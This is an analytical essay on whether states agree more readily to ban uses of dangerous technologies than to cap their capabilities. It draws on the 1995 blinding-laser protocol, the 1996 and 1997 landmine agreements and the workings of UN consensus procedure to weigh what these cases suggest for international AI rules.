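# Bans on Use and Limits on Capability in International Negotiations, and What They Suggest for AI

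## What counts as a ban on use and what counts as a limit on capability

Some international agreements on dangerous technologies forbid a particular act, such as blinding soldiers with a laser or releasing gas in battle. Others limit how powerful the technology itself may be, such as how far a missile may fly or how highly a state may enrich uranium. One hypothesis is that states have often agreed to forbid particular uses of a technology but have found it harder to agree on how capable it may become. However, in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles defined by range, which counts against this hypothesis.

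The question matters for AI because proposals for international rules take both forms. Some would forbid certain uses, such as kinds of mass surveillance. Others, which mostly concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), would stop developers from building models above a certain level of ability, whatever their intended use. Campaigners use "red lines" for both, meaning limits they want nobody ever to cross. If states do agree on uses more easily than on capabilities, people who fear what a model could do face a harder negotiation than people who fear what governments will do with it. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre expect something similar for military AI. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they call a total prohibition unworkable but think states could prohibit some applications.

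### Four kinds of rule

A use ban forbids a particular use of a technology but leaves it legal to make and possess. Laws against texting while driving, for example, let the driver own a phone and carry it in the car. A category ban prohibits a whole class of object, including making, possessing and transferring it, as some countries do with flick knives. A capability limit caps what a technology can do, regardless of its owner's purpose. European Union law requires heavy lorries to carry a device that limits them to 90 kilometres an hour, however carefully they are driven. A supply control is an agreement among sellers not to export items above a certain level of performance, but it doesn't restrict what they keep. The chemists in a town might similarly agree not to sell acid above a certain strength while still keeping strong acid themselves.

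Capability limits need a threshold, the number or test at which the rule begins to apply (for the lorries, 90 kilometres an hour). When a capability is hard to measure, lawmakers choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Many countries define a moped partly by its engine size, although they are worried about its speed. For AI, the usual candidate is the amount of computing power used to train a model. The relationship between a proxy and the capability it stands for can change over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, so a fixed threshold would have let through steadily better systems.

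The same technology can be subject to either kind of rule. States could forbid attacks by small drones that pick out and attack people on their own, but still allow the drones themselves, which would be a ban on use. They could outlaw every armed small drone, autonomous or not, an option that Lamberth and Scharre raise because an inspector cannot see from outside how much a drone decides for itself. They could cap the drones' weight, endurance or payload, which outsiders can observe and owners cannot quickly change. Or the countries that dominate advanced chip production could agree not to export the chips. The nearest precedent is the October 2022 American controls on chips for China, though one government imposed these without an agreement among sellers.

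*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classifies agreements differently, by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply: access to the underlying technology, development and production, the quantity a state holds, and use in war. Caps on quantity alone differ from capability limits because a state with fewer missiles may still have better ones.

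### Adoption, ratification and compliance

When people say that states have "reached consensus" on a rule, they may mean that diplomats adopted a text without objection, that many governments ratified it, or that states follow it in practice. A rule can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state becomes bound by a separate act of consent, most often ratification. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, but it creates no obligations for other states without their consent. A government can therefore allow a text to be adopted at a conference and never join the treaty, as Ebo and Prizeman, both officials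 of the United Nations disarmament office, also point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026).

In July 2017, negotiators adopted the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, but none of the nuclear-weapon states took part. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that it is hard to call any weapons ban successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

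CNAS counts an agreement as a success only if it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from their historical cases that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a binding treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporters, has in their view had some success. Their conclusion is only a judgement across a varied set of cases. Restraint is also hard to interpret, because a state that forgoes a weapon may be keeping a promise or may have no use for it.

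### How the consensus rule works

Under a consensus rule, a conference adopts a text only if no participating state objects. Unlike unanimity, consensus does not require every state to support the text. A government that dislikes much of it can stay silent when the chair asks for objections and record its complaints afterwards. It can also go further and "dissociate" itself from parts of the text. The United States did this in July 2025 with four passages in the final report of a United Nations working group on the security of information technology, over references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, and the report still passed by consensus.

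Consensus allows a single determined state to block a decision. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that even if 192 members of the General Assembly agree on a text, there is no consensus if the one remaining member requests a vote. The presiding officer judges whether anyone has objected, through what InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, calls a "subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting". Presiding officers have judged differently. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making* recounts how the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared consensus at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún despite Bolivia's objection. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. Mexico argued that overwhelming support was enough because the United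 Nations had no settled definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the president ruled that there was no consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

There is a case for letting a single objection block consensus. As DIPublico argues, once a chair may override some number of objections, the conference is in effect voting without having agreed on the majority required. Objections from Washington or Moscow would probably weigh more than objections from La Paz, and negotiators would have less reason to accommodate a minority they could ignore.

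The most important forum for weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on specific weapons by consensus. In *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch blames this practice for letting a few countries block progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's review conference. Human Rights Watch campaigns on both subjects, and "abuse" is its own word for the blocking, but nobody disputes that consensus lets a few countries do this. Under its mandate, set out in a CCW meeting report (2025), the expert group on autonomous weapons must also conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus.

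Objections can also disrupt a meeting before states discuss the substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an annual meeting at which Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the participation of observers. The states met informally instead. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman add that governments can hide behind the one delegation that objects. Whether a text was blocked or adopted therefore does not reliably show how many governments really supported it.

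### Votes, willing states and soft law

The ordinary alternative to consensus is voting. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Roughly 80 per cent of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to a United Nations explainer, but the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the eightieth session. The review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are allowed to vote on matters of substance but have never done so.

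Governments can also leave a blocked forum and write a treaty with whoever is willing. Supporters of a landmine ban did so in the 1990s after the CCW's review conference had failed to agree on comprehensive measures, and their rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Such a treaty can go further than a consensus text because reluctant states cannot block it, but it does not bind those that stay out. Ebo and Prizeman think that looser procedures could win broad support for some humanitarian rules, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. Even willing states tend to return to consensus. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty have made every decision at their three meetings that way, although their rules allow a vote.

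Soft law covers the declarations, recommendations and codes that states endorse without being legally bound. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, is now trying to describe such agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the commission's drafting committee settled in 2026 on a definition whose core is that the agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee included the words "as such" because a non-binding agreement may still help lawyers interpret a binding treaty, and may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) notes that these agreements are growing in number and that several states named flexibility and informality as the agreements' core value.

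Soft law does not, on its own, give one state a legal claim against another that ignores it. In June 2025, for example, Russia's delegation announced that it did not consider itself bound, politically or legally, by a voluntary United Nations framework on managing ammunition, and did not intend to comply. But whether a rule is legally binding is independent of whether it bans a use or limits a capability. The Missile Technology Control Regime is soft law that controls supply, while a binding treaty may contain nothing stricter than a ban on one use.

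### Where the nine cases fall

Nine cases bear on the hypothesis, and several belong under more than one heading.

| Case | What states have adopted or discussed | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol to the CCW | Use ban, with a ban on transfer |
| Landmines | 1996 technical rules, then the 1997 Ottawa Convention | Limits tied to design features, then a category ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Calls for a moratorium | Use ban (proposed) |
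| Chemical weapons | 1925 protocol, then the 1993 convention | Use ban, then a category ban |
| Uranium enrichment | Caps on enrichment level; export rules | Capability limit; supply control |
| Missile range | 1987 US–Soviet treaty; export regime | Category ban with a range threshold; supply control |
| Autonomous weapons | Talks under the CCW | Contested: category ban or rules on use |
| AI surveillance | Bans on particular practices | Use ban |
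| Frontier AI capability | Proposed red lines | Capability limit, often through a proxy |

The two standard examples of successful use bans both restrict more than use. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use these lasers or transfer them to anyone. The Ottawa Convention bans producing and stockpiling anti-personnel mines as well as laying them, so on a strict reading it is a category ban and is only partly evidence about use bans. Some proposed red lines for frontier AI are also hard to classify, because they concern what a system does unprompted, which is neither a person's use of it nor simply a measure of its power.

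The nine cases are well-known ones rather than a random sample, and six concern weapons or the means of making and delivering them. CNAS observes that states compete in military technology without any agreement far more often than with one, and there is no text to study for technologies that diplomats never discussed. Choosing well-known cases may also make use bans look more successful than they are. In the early twentieth century, states agreed on rules for how submarines could attack merchant ships and on limits to the bombing of towns, but these rules on use did not survive the world wars.

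## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

Even a low-energy laser can blind, because the eye focuses the beam onto its own retina. Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the 1960s, and they later began using them to guide bombs and missiles. The 1995 protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, not those used for measuring distance or guiding weapons. Of the nine cases, this one probably fits the hypothesis best.

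### The first proposals, 1986 to January 1995

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference. It would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal, on the ground that they cause unnecessary suffering. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), later took part in the negotiations. Her paper *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) reports that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the draft, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

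Sweden tried again at the United Nations in each of the next few years and failed each time. In a 1988 memorandum, which appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, the US Army's lawyers argued that these failed proposals amounted to an admission that using lasers against people was legal, since nobody would need a new rule if the law already forbade it.

The ICRC held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. At the first, experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture these weapons in quantity, and at the second they studied technical and medical questions. The ICRC called the third because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. That argument assumes that soldiers who aren't blinded would be killed, but rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of their casualties, as Peters (1996)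 points out in *Blinding Laser Weapons*. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while blinded soldiers never do. Experts also doubted that engineers could build a laser guaranteed only to dazzle, since a beam that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. Officials from 22 countries, 37 in all, attended the last meeting in April 1991 in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding with lasers, but the great majority wanted a new protocol to the CCW.

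In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. The agenda had room for other subjects only because Sweden kept pressing for it. In August 1994 Sweden proposed to forbid the use of laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC proposed to forbid blinding by any means as a method of warfare. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke approved of a ban on using lasers to blind, though many wanted wording that would protect range-finders and target designators (lasers that mark a target for a guided weapon). Several later rejected the ICRC's broader version because it did not name a type of weapon.

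By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). If the review conference worked by consensus, as everyone expected, the US objection would be enough to block the protocol.

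### Two weapons near sale and an American reversal

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. According to its sales leaflet, one of its main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser. The LCMS was officially meant for use against enemy sights and sensors, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks the two weapons helped the campaign for a ban. Ministries that had expected such lasers only in the distant future, if ever, now saw them on sale and realized they would spread beyond a few rich armies.

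In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes. The military said all ten were for disrupting optical devices, but all appeared able to blind people as well. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding. Some officers also had doubts. When Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia early that year, their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle people with the devices.

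On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry's department announced that it prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban. But most of the statement defended other military lasers. The department called them "absolutely vital", listed detection, targeting and range-finding among their uses, and accepted that they would sometimes injure eyes by accident. The day before this reversal, according to Peters, the military had signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units, the start of a planned purchase of about 2,500.

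### The negotiation in Vienna

Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the laser talks, set aside four half-day sessions for them because landmines were the conference's main business. At the first session, on 26 September, China took a position for the first time, saying it was ready to negotiate. The second session ended without agreement. On 3 October a small group of states settled the most disputed articles among themselves and presented the result as the only possible compromise. Delegates accepted it on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, by which time the landmine talks had deadlocked.

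Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". Both phrases came from Perry's statement, and delegates understood the first in different ways. The Americans took "specifically" to cover a weapon for which blinding was only one of several functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon that could also damage a sensor. The British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text, so the article covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The Americans included the phrase so that the ban would not cover weapons used against optical systems.

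The test therefore depends on a laser's purpose, not its capability. The range-finder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, within the band of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres that reaches the retina, and can blind. Article 1 does not ban it because its designers built it to measure distance.

Nobody in Vienna suggested defining the weapon by technical characteristics, such as its power or wavelength. Even the ICRC, which wanted the strongest ban, opposed the idea because it thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to write and would considerably delay the protocol. One reason may be that a limit low enough to exclude lasers that damage eyes would probably also have outlawed range-finders and target designators, the lasers governments most wanted to keep. This fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than a defeated proposal would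 be, because states never discussed a capability limit.

Ten states wanted the protocol to ban production as well. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Hoffmann also thought that inspections would have to be intrusive, and the proposal went no further than a note that a later conference might return to it. The protocol did ban transfer. Austria argued that a party might otherwise give the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which could then use it. Some delegations thought that agreeing on use was already hard enough, but they asked their capitals for new instructions and accepted the transfer ban. The dispute over production was about making the weapon rather than how powerful it might be, so it shows the difficulty of moving from a use ban to a category ban.

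Article 2 was the hardest to agree on. The January draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare, which would have covered the misuse of a range-finder. The United States and Britain feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges, and Britain warned that it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, making its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that delegates should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals. Germany then proposed to ban orders to blind instead, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

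The final text requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use lasers, including by training their forces. This replaced a prohibition on soldiers with a duty of care on governments. Doswald-Beck argues that a commander still could not lawfully order troops to blind people with a range-finder. That is a reasonable reading, but the treaty article does not state it.

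Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. The January draft already contained a similar exemption. On the evening of 3 October, negotiators added that the exemption includes lasers "used against optical equipment". This makes sense for a camera, because nobody's eye is behind it, but binoculars focus the beam onto the user's retina and are not themselves harmed. Campaigners at the conference thought the addition undid much of the ban. Doswald-Beck replies that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and direct, and so cannot be incidental.

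### The number in Article 4

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is "seriously disabling", and equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Austria cited this figure, which came from the World Health Organization, in its proposal. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have required a more severe injury to count as blindness.

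The ICRC brought Professor Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries, to Vienna, where he told delegates that visual acuity was the wrong measure. Acuity largely measures blur, which suits diseases such as cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended describing what the victim could no longer do, and a second specialist agreed. A few delegations still insisted on a figure so that they could establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The delegates knew that the acuity scale was a poor fit but kept it because no other scale had international recognition.

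So the negotiators accepted a crude threshold when they needed one, but it measures the victim's injury and does not limit the laser's power. The remark about weapons designers shows that these two kinds of limit are not completely separate, since limiting the injury a weapon may be designed to cause also indirectly limits the weapon. Even so, a laser of any power remains lawful if its designers did not mean it to blind.

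### Membership and compliance

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In March 2025 it had 111 parties, out of 128 for the CCW, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The states outside the CCW include Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria. Peters cites a Pentagon plan from the mid-1990s that listed these four and Iraq as interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Iraq has since joined the CCW. Iran has not, although its delegates spoke in favour of a ban in 1994.

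The protocol has no means of checking compliance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it provides for no inspections or sanctions, does not require states to disclose what they hold, and does not prevent them from developing or stockpiling the weapons. Austria had proposed an article under which parties would consult each other about problems, and India strongly supported it, but the delegates ran out of time.

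The early results were nonetheless good. The Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS programme on 5 October 1995, the day of the last session on the protocol. In 1996, Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

A dispute over the protocol's meaning followed almost at once. On 1 November 1995 Hays Parks, a lawyer in the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General, wrote in a memorandum that the conference had not concluded that blinding an individual enemy soldier with a laser was illegal. In his view, the states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans protested that this would make the protocol "meaningless". Perry rejected the memorandum's reading in May 1996. He accepted that the protocol did not forbid research, development or production, but said he had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we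 are prohibited from using". The text leaves a government's own lawyers much room for interpretation. Perry, as defence secretary, settled this dispute under pressure from Congress, but his answer bound only the United States.

Work on lasers that dazzle continued. As the ban took effect, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) described a green laser that a Californian company was reportedly developing to protect the White House from light aircraft. American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq. The protocol allows this because it covers only permanent blindness, but the experts' warning about distance still applies, since a soldier who points a dazzler at someone too close may blind them permanently.

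In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coastguard ship of blinding members of a Philippine crew with a laser (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). Even if the accusation is correct, proving a breach of the protocol would also require showing that the device's designers intended it to cause permanent blindness, and the protocol provides no procedure for finding that out.

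The same difficulty arises with much more powerful lasers. China's LY-1 is a high-energy laser for destroying drones and missiles, and it could also blind people. Rahmi, Danial and Susanti compare two readings of "specifically designed" in *China’s LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* (2026). Under the first, a weapon is banned if its engineers built it for the purpose of causing permanent blindness. Under the second, which they prefer and attribute to the ICRC, a weapon is banned if permanent blindness is a foreseeable result of its normal use. The second reading would close a loophole, because a government can always claim that its laser is for use against sensors. But it is hard to reconcile with the drafting history, because blindness is also a foreseeable result of using range-finders, and the negotiators wrote Articles 2 and 3 largely to keep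 those lawful.

The protocol has not prevented military lasers from becoming much more capable. In August 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down three drug-cartel drones over the Rio Grande Valley in Texas (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Days later the US Navy's top officer ordered high-energy lasers into service as soon as possible (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*).

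Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls this ban by far the most successful on a new type of weapon. At the time, she wrote, no signatory had violated it and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Without inspections, this can only mean that nobody had reported a violation. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that the lasers had not been used in battle, since blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, but it is much weaker evidence about what states have developed or stored.

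### How much states gave up

Crootof also argues that the ban succeeded because states gave up so little by accepting it. Dazzlers can often do the same job, range-finders stayed legal, and an army may still use a laser to kill, a distinction she calls "morally bizarre". Other evidence supports her argument. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator may not know whether it has hit anyone. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons by 1995 without fully fielding a single system. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the reversal by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

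Lodal's remark is too strong, because parts of the military did want lasers that could blind, even if its most senior officers saw little use for them. Arkin reports that the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons by 1992. The United States also resisted a ban until three weeks before the conference.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) gives more weight to humanitarian motives and to the fear that the weapons would spread. The ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for twenty or thirty years at most. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a similar ban on autonomous weapons when it made this argument, but American military documents support it. The Marine Corps had warned that its own troops risked permanent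 blindness whenever they pointed binoculars at an enemy who had such lasers. A weapon that is attractive while only one side has it can stop being worth having once everyone does, and Norinco's leaflet suggested that everyone soon would.

The cancellation of the LCMS is also hard to explain if states gave up nothing they wanted. The Army had always described it as a weapon against optical equipment, a use that the new protocol arguably left lawful. Perry's Defense Department cancelled it anyway, while its delegates in Vienna were defending the exemption that might have let the program continue.

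## Landmines: technical limits in 1996, a total ban in 1997

The conference that adopted the laser protocol in October 1995 had met mainly to deal with landmines, but it failed to reach an agreement on them. Over the next two years governments wrote two agreements on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. In May 1996 the members of the CCW agreed by consensus on technical standards for mines that armies could keep using. In September 1997 a different group of states, working outside the CCW, agreed to ban the mines altogether. Because both agreements cover the same weapon in the same few years, differences between weapons cannot explain why one set technical limits and the other a total ban.

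### Amended Protocol II

The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines did not cover civil wars, and few states had joined the convention by the time delegates met in Vienna to strengthen the protocol. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, counts 57 ratifications by the end of 1995. Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia, all badly mined, had not ratified. The delegates in Vienna could not agree on the technical requirements for mines or on how long armies should have to meet them. They held two more sessions in 1996 and adopted a revised text on 3 May.

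*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, bans the use of anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. A mine must return a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single lump. Any material that produces this signal meets the requirement, though people often describe it as a minimum iron content.

The protocol also limits how long mines may remain dangerous. When an army scatters them by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Every scattered mine also needs a backup that makes it harmless, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the backup must therefore disable at least 990 of those.

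Hand-laid mines must meet the same standards unless they lie inside a marked and guarded area that keeps civilians out. The army must clear the area before abandoning it, or hand it to another state that accepts the same duties. If the enemy captures the area, these duties lapse until the army regains it. Mines that spray fragments in one direction may stand without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays nearby and keeps watch.

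States could also defer compliance for their existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. It entered into force on 3 December 1998, according to the United Nations status list *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, so the last deferrals ran until December 2007, more than eleven years after the text was adopted. China used this clause, and the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records that Belarus invoked it when it joined in 2004. Goldblat concluded in the protocol's first year that changing how mines were built could not significantly reduce casualties after such a delay.

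### Why the large military powers accepted numbers

The protocol limits how hard a mine can be to detect and how long it can last, but not how deadly it is. A mine that destroys itself after 30 days is as deadly on its first day as one that lasts for decades. A commander who scatters mines to stop an advance has little use for them a year later, when they may block the commander's own troops. Armies that did want long-lasting mines, such as along a fortified border, could keep them under the exemption for fenced areas.

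The limits also suited the United States, which already owned large numbers of self-destructing mines. In 1996 President Clinton ended American use of "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely, everywhere except Korea. A 2020 Department of Defense policy still relied on the protocol's distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines. Countries with older stocks had more to lose, but the nine-year deferral gave them time to modify or replace their mines. There would also be no inspections. The parties promised to consult one another, report annually and punish serious violations by their own people.

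The protocol has much looser rules for anti-vehicle mines. Those scattered from a distance need a self-destruct or self-neutralizing mechanism only "to the extent feasible". In the following decade, CCW members tried to agree on stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines, but the talks produced no new protocol. A UNODA document from the talks lists detectability and active life, which states had already regulated for anti-personnel mines, as the most controversial issues.

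This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because states reached consensus on numerical technical limits when the limits required them to give up little. That consensus does not show that they would accept a cap on a weapon's power as easily. Even limits on lifespan and detectability failed when states tried to apply them to mines that armies valued more.

### The Ottawa process

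By the time delegates adopted the protocol, more than 30 governments, including the United States, had said they favoured a total ban. Goldblat thought it unclear whether and where they would negotiate one. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

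Austria wrote the first drafts of the treaty. A government had to endorse the goal of a ban before it could take a full part in the final negotiations. Opponents could attend as observers but could not use the talks to argue against having a ban. The conference met in Oslo in September 1997. Its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, though the delegates did not need one.

The United States' conditions in Oslo were an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and a definition that would let it keep the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines to protect them. The other states would have had to compromise in the CCW or end up without a treaty, but in Oslo they refused. The Americans withdrew, and the conference adopted the text on 18 September.

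The Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can request more time for clearance. They may keep a small number of mines for training. The treaty does not allow reservations.

The definition of an anti-personnel mine also changed. Amended Protocol II defines it as a mine "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. In a declaration that Verdragenbank reproduces, Austria explained that "primarily" was meant only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. Campaigners feared that armies would use the word to exempt any mine with two purposes, much as some delegations had hoped to use "specifically designed" in the laser protocol. The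 Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily" and wrote the exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices into the text.

In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty banning landmines. Delval and Rogers of the Estonian think tank ICDS point out in *Legality and Reality* that China, Russia and the United States, three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, never joined.

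### Why "none" was easier to check than one in a thousand

A reliability rate is hard to verify even with full access to the mines. Suppose inspectors want to be 95 per cent sure that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance that none of *n* mines still worked would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3,000. The inspectors would therefore have to lay about 3,000 mines, wait 120 days and find that none still worked. Amended Protocol II gives no outsider the right to run such a test.

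A live mine in a field also does not prove that anyone has broken the protocol. It may have been laid less than 120 days ago, be one of those the protocol allows to fail to deactivate, or have been inside a fenced area until the enemy overran the position. Until 2007, it might also have come from the stock of a state that had deferred compliance.

A total ban removes most of these excuses, so outsiders can work with much cruder evidence. Human Rights Watch (2025), for example, cites photographs and videos on social media as growing evidence that Ukraine, a party to the Ottawa Convention, is using anti-personnel mines, whereas a photograph could not establish a failure rate. The convention itself relies mainly on states' own reports and on requests for clarification. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, does much of the checking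 through its annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

Even under a total ban, it can be hard to establish who laid a mine. After border clashes in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodian forces of planting mines that injured its soldiers, which Cambodia denied. The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* still attributes mines on that border to "unconfirmed actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

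The simpler rule, a total ban, was also easier to campaign for. A campaigner can ask a minister in one sentence to give up a weapon that maims children. A campaigner who asks for a lower failure rate has to accept that some mines will still maim children, and has to argue with the ministry's engineers about how many mines that should be.

### How campaigners created the stigma

Armies had treated mines as ordinary equipment for most of the twentieth century. Price (1998) argues in *Reversing the Gun Sights* that campaigners changed this by teaching governments what their security interests were. Scholars had already shown that campaigners could create new international norms, but mostly outside security. Price chose landmines as a hard case because people usually expect states to decide for themselves which weapons they need.

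Price describes several techniques that campaigners used. They gathered and publicized information about victims, which turned a routine weapon into a political problem. They built networks that connected aid workers and doctors in mined countries with officials elsewhere. They also used "grafting", his term for attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. They presented mines as a breach of the old rule against indiscriminate weapons and compared them to chemical weapons. Finally, they demanded that governments justify their mines in public. This shifted the burden of proof from campaigners to officials, who now had to show that the weapon was necessary.

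The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger* reports that six non-profit groups, none of them especially large or rich, formed the core of the campaign in 1992, and that it later won support from hundreds of organizations in more than 60 countries. The treaty adopted the campaign's way of describing the problem. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, begins with mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week".

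Some of the best evidence for Price's account comes from the United States, which never joined the treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Stigma may not be the whole reason, since American forces rarely had to defend a fixed line in those years, but the restraint lasted through several wars.

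But the campaign seems to have been least persuasive where governments thought they might need mines. Finland ratified the treaty only in 2012, Poland followed, and both have since left. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists high uncertainty about policy among the conditions for such campaigns to succeed. In the 1990s, after the Cold War, many European governments were unsure whether they would ever again have to defend a land border, but those next to Russia now consider this much more likely.

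### Stockpiles, casualties and use since 1999

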